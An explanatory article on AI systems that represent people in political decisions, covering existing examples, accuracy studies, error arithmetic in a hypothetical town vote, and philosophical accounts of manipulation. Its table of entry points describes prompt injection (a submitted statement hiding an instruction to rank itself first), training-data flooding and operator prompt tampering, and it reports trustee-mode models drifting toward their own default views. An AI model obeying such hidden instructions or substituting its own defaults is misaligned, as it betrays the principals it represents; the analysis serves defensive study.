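# Preventing the manipulation of AI political representatives by outside parties

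## What an AI political representative is and how it reaches a position

An AI political representative is an AI system that states positions, deliberates, negotiates or votes on behalf of a person or group, called its principal. For example, a resident might tell it what she thinks about housing and traffic, then let it write her contribution to a council consultation and rank other people's proposals. Nearly all of these systems run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most are still experiments.

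The case for AI political representatives rests on people's limited attention. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral dissertation from Toulouse, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), describes an election as a choice between bundles. A voter who likes one party's tax plan and another's climate plan must still choose one party's whole programme, because few people have time to judge every proposal separately. Software that holds a record of the voter's views could go through the proposals one at a time.

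This arrangement also gives other people a chance to influence the representative, because the principal is usually absent when it acts and several people and companies can reach the material it works from. An outside party is anyone other than the principal who tries to change what the representative does. This includes strangers and rival campaigns, as well as the model's developer and the operator (the body that runs the platform and sets its rules) when they go beyond what the principal has authorised.

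### Four kinds of representative

Existing and proposed systems fall into four kinds, which differ mostly in whom they act for and how they got the role. Of the examples below, only Albania's Diella holds public office, and none casts a binding vote.

A personal delegate acts for one individual. César Hidalgo, who studies complex systems, proposed the idea in 2018 as "augmented democracy". Each citizen would train a software agent on their own preferences, and the agent could take part in decisions that the citizen has no time for. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sketch a similar "political proxy" in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025). Their proxy infers a position from its owner's voting history and past conversations, and asks the owner only when it cannot infer one confidently. They present advice on how to vote as a natural extension of existing tools, and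 a proxy that casts the vote itself as far more speculative.

Gudiño-Rosero tested part of the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In an online experiment, 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half of the volunteers and used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time. A delegate that has interviewed its principal would have much more information than these details. Gudiño-Rosero's dissertation also concluded that language models are not ready for full deployment, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so that conclusion may not hold for newer ones.

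A model of a party or group represents its members collectively. Gudiño-Rosero built such models for six Swiss parties from the records of 138 members of parliament, mainly roll-call votes, speeches and party papers from 2003 to 2023. Each lawmaker has a software agent that looks up that lawmaker's record and writes a position on a given measure. Gudiño-Rosero supplies the lawmaker's actual vote, so the agent doesn't decide how to vote. Another language model acts as mediator and drafts four joint statements. The agents rate the statements and comment on the best-rated one, and the cycle runs five times.

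On twelve measures that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026, the joint statements often covered more of a party's internal factions than the party's own press release did. This was true for 10 of 12 measures for the Social Democrats but only 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party. These models are still a research exercise, and the ratings came from the lawmaker agents rather than from actual lawmakers.

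An AI candidate or party asks voters for a mandate. The philosopher and artist Asker Bryld Staunæs founded Denmark's Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars, in May 2022. The party used machine learning to derive its programme from the texts of Danish fringe parties since 1970, and it aims to represent the 20 percent or so of Danes who do not vote. They never appointed it, so its claim to speak for them is hard to check. Voters have shown little interest in such candidates. Gudiño-Rosero notes that an "AI Mayor" in Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Kayser-Bril reports in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Victor Miller, who claimed to have put artificial intelligence on the ballot, received 327 of 11,500 votes when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024.

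An AI office-holder holds a post without being elected. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's services website, as a minister in charge of public procurement. Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). Diella's known powers are narrower than its title suggests. A presidential decree makes Rama responsible for Diella, and Kayser-Bril concludes that the system is not really part of the government. Diella addressed parliament from a screen that month but had no vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber (Fortune, 2025).

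Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, describes Diella as a chatbot that works within set limits, and quotes an IT expert who sees no public evidence that it has become an autonomous decision-maker. Its role may grow, because Rama has since announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join it in a new procurement system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the state agency that developed Diella is under investigation for alleged bid-rigging.

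### Training, prompts, memory and retrieval

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's software has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions. This general-purpose model is the base model on which an operator builds a representative. It already leans one way or another on many political questions before any principal uses it, because of the text it learned from and the developer's later training.

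Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, more specific dataset. In the Brazilian test, Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned the models on the volunteers' choices, retraining about 12% of the network and leaving the rest unchanged.

A prompt is the text a model receives each time it is used. It contains the operator's instructions, the question, and anything else the operator's software adds, joined into one sequence. It does not change the model's parameters. A representative's memory is usually a stored document about the principal that the software pastes into the prompt each time. Retrieval is a search of a private collection or the open web, whose results go into the prompt so that the model can use them in its answer.

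Gudiño-Rosero compared fine-tuning with retrieval on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fine-tuned version reproduced the preferences of the whole Brazilian group better, but the comparison was somewhat uneven because the retrieved document only summarised the programme of each volunteer's favourite candidate. The two methods also differ in how long tampering lasts and how easily it can be found. A change to the model's parameters affects every later conversation and is hard to identify by inspecting their values. Tampering with a stored or retrieved document works only while the software keeps using that document, and it leaves text that an auditor can find.

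### From interview to collective statement on Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate for their users. By May 2026 the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each deliberation produces a consensus statement, a single text meant to express what the group can agree on. The researchers published their main prompts, so a reader can follow how a position forms from beginning to end.

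The base model is a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Users can also connect their own agent, built with software called OpenClaw, which may run on a different model with different instructions. The platform handles both kinds of agent through the same interface. For the agents it hosts, the operator writes a separate prompt for each job: chatting with the user, looking for new deliberations, writing an opinion, drafting a statement and ranking statements. Some of these prompts contain substantive choices. For example, in the ranking prompt the operator asks the agent to rank vague statements low, and a user who would be happy with a vague compromise has no obvious way of knowing that.

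The agent interviews the user in a casual chat, asking one short question at a time. It saves whatever seems meaningful in a free-text profile, which serves as its memory in every deliberation. The user can edit the profile, but the agent can also change it while the user is away. The agent reviews the open deliberations on a schedule that the user sets, which Low and colleagues call a heartbeat. Each time, it joins those for which its memory seems sufficient and saves anything new about the user's values.

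The model writes each opinion from the user's profile, without seeing any other participant's text. The operator asks for two to four sentences that start with a clear claim and don't hedge, or for a plain admission that the user has no clear position if the profile gives no signal. Low and colleagues found that opinions written from memory alone tend to resemble one another. Any agent may then propose a candidate consensus statement, which it drafts after reading every opinion in the deliberation. Agents in other designs use a wider range of sources. The Swiss party agents consult a structured archive of parliamentary records, and a personal proxy might search the web for the arguments on a ballot question.

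Every agent then ranks all the candidate statements, using a prompt that contains the statements and its user's profile and opinion. If a candidate arrives late, the platform inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking, and the agents can move it up or down at their next heartbeat. Until then, the count includes rankings of a statement that most of the agents have not processed.

The platform combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If more agents rank A above B than B above A, A wins that pair, and a statement that wins all its pairs wins outright. Majorities can form a cycle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. In that case the method compares chains of pairwise wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. The winner is the statement whose strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest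 chain back.

Users can edit or withdraw an opinion, change a ranking or rewrite their profile at any time, and the platform recounts immediately, but few users correct anything. A weekly email shows each user one recent action by their agent. To choose the action, a language model compares each unreviewed one with the stored profile and scores the risk that it misrepresents the user. An action that matches an inaccurate profile would therefore get a low risk score.

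### A town vote, with its entry points

Suppose a town of 1,000 citizens votes on a congestion charge for drivers who enter the centre. Each citizen has a representative, based on Habermolt's design, that casts one vote for or against. If every representative follows its citizen's wishes, the charge fails by 480 votes to 520. An outside party who wants it to pass could intervene at several points.

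| Stage | Who can reach it, apart from the principal | What that could look like in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer; anyone whose writing ends up in the training text | A lobby group fills the web with articles for the charge before the developer gathers its data |
| Operator's instructions | The operator and its staff; an intruder in its systems | Someone adds a line to the prompt that favours "modern" transport policy |
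| Interview and memory | The operator, which shapes the interview and stores the profile; anyone with the principal's password | Leading questions put "hates traffic" into a profile and leave out "cannot afford the charge" |
| Documents read | Other participants, through their opinions and messages; whoever words the question; publishers of pages that a search turns up | A page that imitates an official study comes first in the search results |
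| Opinion | The developer and the operator, through the model and the prompt | Where a profile is thin, the model supplies its own usual answer |
| Ranking | Any participant who can add a statement | A submitted statement hides an instruction to rank it first |
| Aggregation | The operator, which picks the counting rule; anyone who can register many agents | One person opens accounts for citizens who do not exist |
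| Correction | The operator, which decides what users see; anyone who can pay or threaten a principal | The weekly email shows a harmless action and omits the altered vote |

The charge loses by 40 votes, but an outside party can pass it 501 to 499 by switching 21, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. The outside party would need to add 41 fake voters to win 521 to 520, or keep 41 opponents' representatives from voting to win 480 to 479.

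Ordinary mistakes are much less likely to change the outcome if they affect both sides at the same rate than if they all favor one side. If each representative independently has a one-in-ten chance of getting its principal's view backwards, the expected count is 484 in favor and 516 against, and the charge still fails about 19 times in 20. If every mistake instead counts an opponent as a supporter, mistakes about 21 of the 520 opponents, or about 4%, are enough to reverse the result.

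## What authentic representation means and how it is measured

To judge whether an outside party has misled a representative, people need to know what the representative should have done. Three standards for this are in use. Suppose a nurse in the town tells her representative that she opposes the congestion charge because she drives to work.

Under the stated-views standard, the representative is authentic if it votes against the charge, because she has said she opposes it. This is easy to check when she has expressed a view, but the standard offers little guidance otherwise.

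Under the reflective standard, authentic representation matches what the represented person would think with more time and better information. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this standard to Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "extrapolated volition", the values people would hold if they were better informed and more rational. Nobody can observe such a view directly, so someone has to estimate it.

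A representative meets the authorisation standard if it stays within what the person it represents has permitted. It can have high fidelity, meaning that it matches views she holds or would endorse, and still fail this standard, for example if she asked to be consulted before a vote and it voted without asking her.

### Delegates, trustees and a disputed vote

Political theorists have long debated whether human representatives should act as delegates, who follow the expressed preferences of the people they represent, or as trustees, who follow their own judgement about what is best. The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the electors of Bristol*, delivered in November 1774 on his election to Parliament: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Burke added that a member should not act on a constituency's "hasty opinion" when it plainly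 conflicts with the good of the whole community.

Burke later acted against Bristol's wishes, notably on trade with Ireland. According to the introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, this made him so unpopular that he withdrew from the 1780 election there and took a safe seat elsewhere.

Fulay and colleagues use James Madison to illustrate the delegate because, in *Federalist* No. 10, he described representative government as a delegation of power to a few elected citizens and warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge. But he is an imperfect example, because in the same essay he hoped that elected representatives would refine the public's views.

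The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued against trying to reconcile the two models. For Pitkin, representation makes both demands at once. She also described a "formalistic" view of representation, which looks at the institutional arrangements that give a representative the role. The authorisation standard belongs to this view.

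Whether anyone manipulated the nurse's representative can depend on which of the two models applies. Suppose her profile also records that her son has asthma. Before the vote, the representative retrieves a report that the charge would clean the air around schools, and it votes in favour. On the delegate model, it failed to represent her whether or not the report was true, because she had said no. On the trustee model, it did its job if the report is sound, but if a lobby group invented the figures, the group misled it.

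Now suppose the lobby group sends its invented figures to the nurse instead. She believes them and tells her representative to vote yes, and it does. A delegate has done nothing wrong, even though the group deceived the nurse, but a trustee should have noticed that the figures were false. An auditor who only compares votes with stated views would raise an alarm over the true report in the first case and find nothing wrong in the second.

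A practical approach is for the nurse to specify in advance whether her representative may depart from her stated views, on which subjects, and whether it must ask her first. This authorisation doesn't settle what is good for her, but it gives an auditor a written rule to check. Fulay and colleagues likewise argue that if a system acts as a trustee to any degree, its users should know.

### What happened when models acted as trustees

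Fulay and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters and picked fifteen policies. Ten were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, and five had broad expert support, such as requiring vaccination for school. They worded each policy in two opposite ways so that a habit of answering "yes" would not distort the results. They also asked each of four models for its opinion without mentioning a voter, to find the model's default.

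In the delegate condition, the model predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee condition, it scored how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then combined the scores:

U(yes) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

They did the same for "no" and recorded a vote for whichever answer had the higher total. The number α lies between 0 and 1; near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and near 0 it hardly counts. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the model's default when the trustee was set to favour long-term interests.

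| Votes on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

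The defaults on these policies leaned liberal, so the trustees moved Republican profiles far to the left and Democratic ones slightly to the right. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. In one exception to the pattern, Claude Sonnet's trustee votes on the minimum wage agreed with its default less often than its delegate votes did.

The trustee condition also had a benefit on the five policies where experts agree, moving votes towards the expert position. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults matched expert opinion on all five, so the experiment can't show whether the models reasoned their way to the expert view or just reverted to their defaults again.

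No real voters took part, so none could say whether a trustee's vote served them. The 19% for Republican profiles may also be too low. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found in one experiment that conservatism was more strongly linked to opposing price regulation in models imitating particular people than in the people themselves. If the delegate condition similarly exaggerated Republicans' views, that exaggeration explains some of the jump to 62%. Still, the comparison of delegates and trustees suggests that a trustee gives more influence to whoever shapes the model's default, and that this influence is hard to see because a trustee is allowed to depart from what its principal said.

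### The outcome that the principal's own participation would have produced

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) consider a representative good if the collective outcome is the same, on average, as it would have been had the human taken part.

In simplified notation, let H stand for how all the participants would behave if they took part themselves, and let R stand for the same group with representatives replacing some or all of them. A mechanism τ turns what everybody says or does into an outcome ω. It could be a vote count, or a mediator that writes a consensus statement. Q(ω) lists how much each participant values that outcome. The gap between representatives and humans is then

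D(H, R) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | H, τ], E[Q(ω) | R, τ] )

Here E is an average over chance, and L measures the distance between the two lists of average values. The maximum is the worst case among the mechanisms and valuations considered. A gap of zero means the representatives are equivalent to the humans for this decision.

Jarrett and colleagues considered a simpler test, under which the representative must be a clone that says everything with the same probability as the human would. They rejected it as too strict in some ways, since a representative needn't copy its principal's spelling mistakes. They also found it too lenient about small errors, because a model that is slightly off at each step can drift far from the human over several rounds. They proved that every perfect clone passes the outcome test, and that other representatives also pass whenever some features of what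 people say don't affect how much they value the result.

The outcome test can miss a representative's mistakes in large votes. If the nurse's representative wrongly votes yes, the town's count goes from 480 to 481 and the charge still fails, so the representative gets a perfect score. Each of 20 others that make the same mistake also gets one, even though the 21 mistakes together pass the charge. An evaluator can catch these mistakes by replacing all the voters with their representatives at once, or by including a mechanism under which the nurse's vote alone decides.

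The paper's experiment showed a similar effect. It used records from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. The participants wrote opinions, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, they criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, to write critiques, then reran the revision with the model's critiques replacing those of one group member or the whole group.

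The trained models lowered participants' estimated agreement with the final statement little or not at all, while untrained models lowered it significantly. In a second test, another model compared the new statements with the originals. The weakest model fell 13% short of the best possible score when it replaced one person and 30% short when it replaced the whole group. The researchers attributed the difference to the mediator, which tended to ignore unusual critiques. That limits the harm one bad representative can do, but it also means a person with an unusual view could be badly represented without visibly changing the result.

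A model estimated the agreement in this experiment, and the participants never rated the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues say that they built the representatives for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

Taking part in a discussion also changes people's preferences, which makes them harder to represent. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. People who joined a discussion with AI agents changed their own preferred division by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 points for people who had an agent speak for them. The difference is small but statistically significant. To meet Jarrett and colleagues' criterion, a representative would have to predict such changes of mind, which the principal may never go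 through if she doesn't take part herself.

### How accurate representatives are when nobody attacks them

A representative that votes against its principal's wishes may simply have made a mistake. To detect manipulation, an auditor therefore needs a baseline of the errors the same system makes when nobody interferes. The best approach is to run the same representative on the same question with and without the suspicious material, several times each, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The baseline should also record which side the errors help. In the town, an attacker needs 21 votes, or 2.1% of the electorate, and ordinary errors can easily hide a change that small unless the auditor has a large sample.

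A Brazilian experiment that Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo first published in 2024 gives an early baseline. The best model correctly predicted about 77% of people's choices between pairs of policies from a list of 67, and three other models each predicted about 70%. The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

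All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. The order of the options also affected the models' answers. In some cases, a model gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the options.

Those models had never talked to the people whose choices they predicted, but interviewing people doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In Hall, Fleming and Mayhew's *Training AI to Govern for Us*, about 30 Stanford students each trained a personal agent by talking to it in class. The agents, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then voted on ten shareholder proposals that the students had voted on earlier. They matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Two agents matched their students on all ten. Those students had pushed their agents towards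 hard questions or told them to argue back, but two cases are too few to show that this works.

The class also had trouble with the stated-views standard because students were not sure what they thought about many proposals. Sometimes they felt they were letting the AI do their thinking. A mismatch could then mean either that the agent was wrong or that the student had no settled view to match.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions were within deliberations on Habermolt, the deliberation website. They converted each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists using cosine similarity, where a score near 1 means the texts are very similar. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after the agent had interviewed its user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase,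 "Technical safety governance is".

These scores don't measure fidelity, since people who agree should have similar opinions. But memory-based agents seem to lose some of the differences between their users, and may be giving the model's usual answer instead. Agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the problem is probably not specific to one model. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive. The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who completed an interview may differ from those who didn't.

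Other research supports this. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict individuals' answers to personality questionnaires. Many had a low average error because they stayed close to the typical answer, though GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier findings that models imitating individuals drift towards the base model's own tendencies, and warns that these errors remain when researchers combine the simulated individuals into a population. In a test closer to voting, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and asked which party suited them. The model did roughly what an ordinary voting advice website does, but with apparent biases.

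### Why shared errors matter more than average error

The town's result can survive many random errors but not a few that all favour the charge. If each representative independently has a 15% chance of error, the expected number of yes votes is

480 × 0.85 + 520 × 0.15 = 408 + 78 = 486

Luck moves the count by about 11 votes in a typical run, so the charge still fails about nine times in ten.

If a shared bias causes 5% of opponents to be counted as supporters, and there are no other errors, the charge gets 506 votes and passes. The system still represents 97.4% of citizens correctly. A town that chose between the two systems by average accuracy would therefore pick this one, which gives the wrong result.

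More generally, if a is the share of supporters whose votes are cast the wrong way and b is the same share of opponents, the expected number of yes votes is 480 − 480a + 520b. The charge is likely to pass once 520b − 480a exceeds 20. This can happen without an attacker if the representatives understand supporters better than opponents. With error rates of 20% for supporters and 25% for opponents, the expected count is 514 yes votes, and about 77% of citizens are represented correctly, which is close to the best Brazilian result.

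Errors can also be correlated without favouring either side in advance. For example, all the representatives may misread the same ambiguous sentence on the ballot, in a direction nobody can predict. If the error rate is again 15%, but any two representatives' departures from their expected votes have a correlation of just 0.01, the expected count stays at 486 while the typical swing grows from 11 votes to about 37.

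| Errors in the town vote | Citizens represented correctly, on average | Expected yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 480 | Fails |
| 15% on both sides, independent | 85% | 486 | Fails about 9 times in 10 |
| 15% on both sides, correlation 0.01 | 85% | 486 | Fails about 2 times in 3 |
| 20% of supporters, 25% of opponents, independent | 77.4% | 514 | Passes about 5 times in 6 |
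| 5% of opponents only | 97.4% | 506 | Passes |

As the number of voters grows, independent errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors do not. In a town of 10,000 with the same split, independent errors of 15% would change the result less than once in 10,000 votes, while a shared 5% tilt among opponents would still cause the charge to pass every time.

Representatives built on the same base model, with the same instructions, can share an error in many ways. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, switching from delegate to trustee moved votes towards the default by 11 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. A net movement of 2.1 points changes the town's result.

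### Whether fair voting rules absorb the errors

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) reached the more reassuring conclusion that fair voting rules can withstand the biases of AI voters. The researchers simulated 363 elections, using data from American presidential elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose local projects to fund from a public budget. They gave language models each voter's characteristics, had them fill in a ballot, and compared the ballots and the winners with the real ones.

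The models matched individual choices 84.5% of the time in the American elections, treated as a choice between two options. On the Aarau ballots, the match was only about 28% in a survey with five projects and about 6% in the actual vote with 33. The models' ballots reproduced the winning projects much better than they reproduced individual choices, at least under proportional rules, where the match averaged 69.9%.

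One of these rules, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal share of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supported. A project wins if its supporters' shares can cover its cost. The usual method funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The winners it picked matched the real winners considerably less often.

Majumdar and colleagues say the result extends only so far, because cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares and so tend to win even when many ballots change. The method also selects more projects, and when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

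A proportional rule can divide a budget among many projects, but it doesn't help with the congestion charge, because the town can't adopt 48% of a yes/no decision. Majumdar and colleagues used simple majority for the American elections and did not test a fairer rule there.

They also studied errors that models make on their own, without an attacker who chooses which votes to change. Proportional rules should still limit such an attacker when a budget is divided, because someone who controls 3% of the representatives controls roughly 3% of the money, whereas in a close majority vote the same 3% can decide the outcome.

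## When outside influence counts as manipulation

A representative would be useless if no outside party could influence it, because it needs facts and arguments, and most of them come from people who want something. In the town with the congestion charge, the nurse's representative should read the bus company's figures, the shopkeepers' objections and other citizens' comments. It is hard to tell this influence apart from the kind the town should keep out.

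Much recent research on AI and manipulation, such as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), is about AI systems that manipulate their users rather than outsiders who manipulate AI systems. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) covers attacks on agents. It separates adversarial third parties, who slip instructions into what an agent reads, from advertisers, platform operators, developers and tool providers, who shape its behaviour through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives. It also concludes that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion.

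Philosophers have studied the distinction between manipulation and other kinds of influence for decades, but nearly always with a human target in mind. Their accounts need some adjusting when the target is an AI that acts for someone else.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls their version of this view especially influential. This definition clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open.

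Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues against defining manipulation as hidden influence, because some manipulation is obvious. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may know what he is doing. Klenk also objects that, under this definition, a customer who sees through a salesman's trick was never manipulated. Whether the trick counted as manipulation would then depend on how alert the customer was, and victims would seem partly to blame for not noticing. Policymakers might decide to educate the public and leave the manipulators alone.

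Whether influence on a representative counts as manipulation depends partly on whom it is hidden from. White text on a white page, for example, is invisible to a person but is ordinary input to a language model. The relevant person is the principal, because the representative acts for her. But she sees almost nothing it reads, so nearly every influence on it, including honest ones, is hidden from her in a weak sense. A more useful standard is whether she could discover the influence with reasonable effort, for instance by opening a log of the documents her representative used and who wrote them. If the operator keeps no log, she can't tell a bus company's real letter from a forgery.

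### Bypassing reason

On a second account, persuasion gives people reasons, while manipulation bypasses their ability to weigh reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "bypassing" is hard to define. If it means avoiding deliberation entirely, only things like hypnosis count as manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, dressing up for a job interview also counts.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons or sound arguments. In his example, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques thinks life is worth living only if God exists. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who accepts them after careful reflection and kills himself. In Gorin's view, James manipulated Jacques even though Jacques reasoned well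 from his own beliefs.

A language model processes everything in its prompt with the same calculation, so it has no separate faculty of reason for a trick to bypass. An auditor can still ask whether what changed a representative's vote was relevant to the question. The order of the options is irrelevant, yet it affected the models' answers in the Brazilian experiment, and someone who knew this about a representative could exploit it. Gorin describes a doctor who similarly puts a patient off a treatment by mentioning the 10% who die and not the 90% who survive.

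The auditor could also compare how the representative votes when given a suspicious document with how it votes when given a neutral rewrite that keeps all the facts. If the vote returns to what it was before the representative saw the document, the wording caused the change.

### Trickery and pressure

On the trickery account, a manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, quotes Claudia Mills's version, in which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons "disguised as good". The account applies fairly easily to machine targets because it depends largely on what the manipulator knows and does. A lobby group that invents pollution figures for AI representatives to read is using trickery, whether or not a language model has beliefs in the human sense.

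The manipulator's knowledge can be hard to establish, though. Noggle notes that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, and it isn't clear whose opinion of the reasons should count. The problem gets worse if software writes the text and nobody checks it.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants someone to do something and doesn't care whether the chosen method reveals any reasons for doing it. A campaign that tests a hundred versions of a web page and publishes whichever one changes the most chatbot answers would qualify, even if every sentence were true. The definition also covers much of what parents do with small children, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong.

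Others see manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset if she refuses. A representative has no such relationship to protect, so the most direct way to apply this kind of pressure is through the principal. If the nurse's employer hints that he wants a yes, she may change her instructions, and an audit of what her representative read would not reveal the employer's pressure.

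### A three-part test

None of these definitions covers every case. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks no definition can, and that influences simply resemble the clear cases to different degrees. That is a good reason to treat the following questions as signs of manipulation and not as strict requirements:

1. Was the influence hidden from the principal, so that she couldn't have discovered it with reasonable effort?
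2. Would she reject it if she learned of it?
3. Did it work by something other than relevant reasons?

The second question comes from two political theorists Noggle discusses. Robert Goodin asked whether an influence was deceptive and went against the target's "putative will", meaning what she would otherwise have chosen. James Fishkin asked whether the target would accept the change in her views if she thought about it under good conditions.

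The nurse may dislike any argument that leads to a yes vote, so she should judge the method by asking whether she would object to it even if it had produced the vote she wanted. By this test, a hidden instruction to vote *no* on the charge is also manipulation, even though she wants a no vote. Goodin's version would not count it. But Massimo Renzo, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that people can be manipulated into doing what they have reason to do, if they do it for the wrong reason. Counting it also makes practical sense, because an attacker who can insert an instruction to vote no could later insert one to vote yes.

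Outside influence is manipulation if the answers to all three questions are yes, and ordinary persuasion if they are all no. When the answers are mixed, the second question should carry the most weight, because the representative's job is to act for the principal. The principal can also settle some cases in advance, for example by telling the representative to ignore anonymous sources.

| Case | Hidden? | Would she reject it? | Other than relevant reasons? | Result |
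|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed open letter from a lobby group | No | No | No | Persuasion |
| Campaign page written for chatbots | Partly | Depends on the techniques | Depends on the techniques | Unclear |
| True but one-sided flood of articles | If the group conceals its role | Probably, if concealed | Partly | Manipulation if concealed, otherwise unclear |
| Instruction hidden in a comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
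| Real citizens posting centrally written text | Usually | Depends on how the platform uses the posts | Partly | Unclear |

Suppose a bus company signs an open letter arguing that the charge would clean the air, but its real motive is to gain passengers. The letter would fail Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion, as Noggle sets them out, because persuaders must offer the reasons that convinced them. That seems too strict for a representative. The accuracy of the air-quality figures doesn't depend on who cites them, and the signature lets readers allow for the company's interest. The letter better fits what Nathaniel Klemp calls "strategic persuasion", which he considers a legitimate part of politics, though less desirable than open deliberation.

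It also makes little difference whether a chatbot wrote the letter. In their 2023 essay *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI help shouldn't matter when the text matches a real person's intent, but they want disclosure of who funds lobbying. If the bus company published the letter through a front group called Parents for Clean Air, the answer to the first question would change even though the argument stayed the same.

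A campaign page written for chatbots is harder to classify. Clear headings and a short summary help a model find facts, much as a press office helps journalists. Imitating the layout of an official study is different, because it makes the page look more credible than it is. Many real pages could do both. Testing a neutral rewrite of the page would show how much of its effect came from the facts, but not how much of the remaining influence the nurse should tolerate.

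The flood of articles shows why Gorin's argument matters. Every article may be accurate and relevant, but their number suggests that many people reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose a careful reader is 20% confident that the charge would reduce pollution, and that a favourable article is 1.5 times as likely to appear if this is true as if it is false. One article multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by 1.5, raising the reader's confidence to about 27%. Ten independent articles multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, raising it to 94%. If one group commissioned all ten, together they should count for about as much as one article, or less if the group would have published them whether or not the charge would reduce pollution. A representative that doesn't know one group commissioned them could become far too confident.

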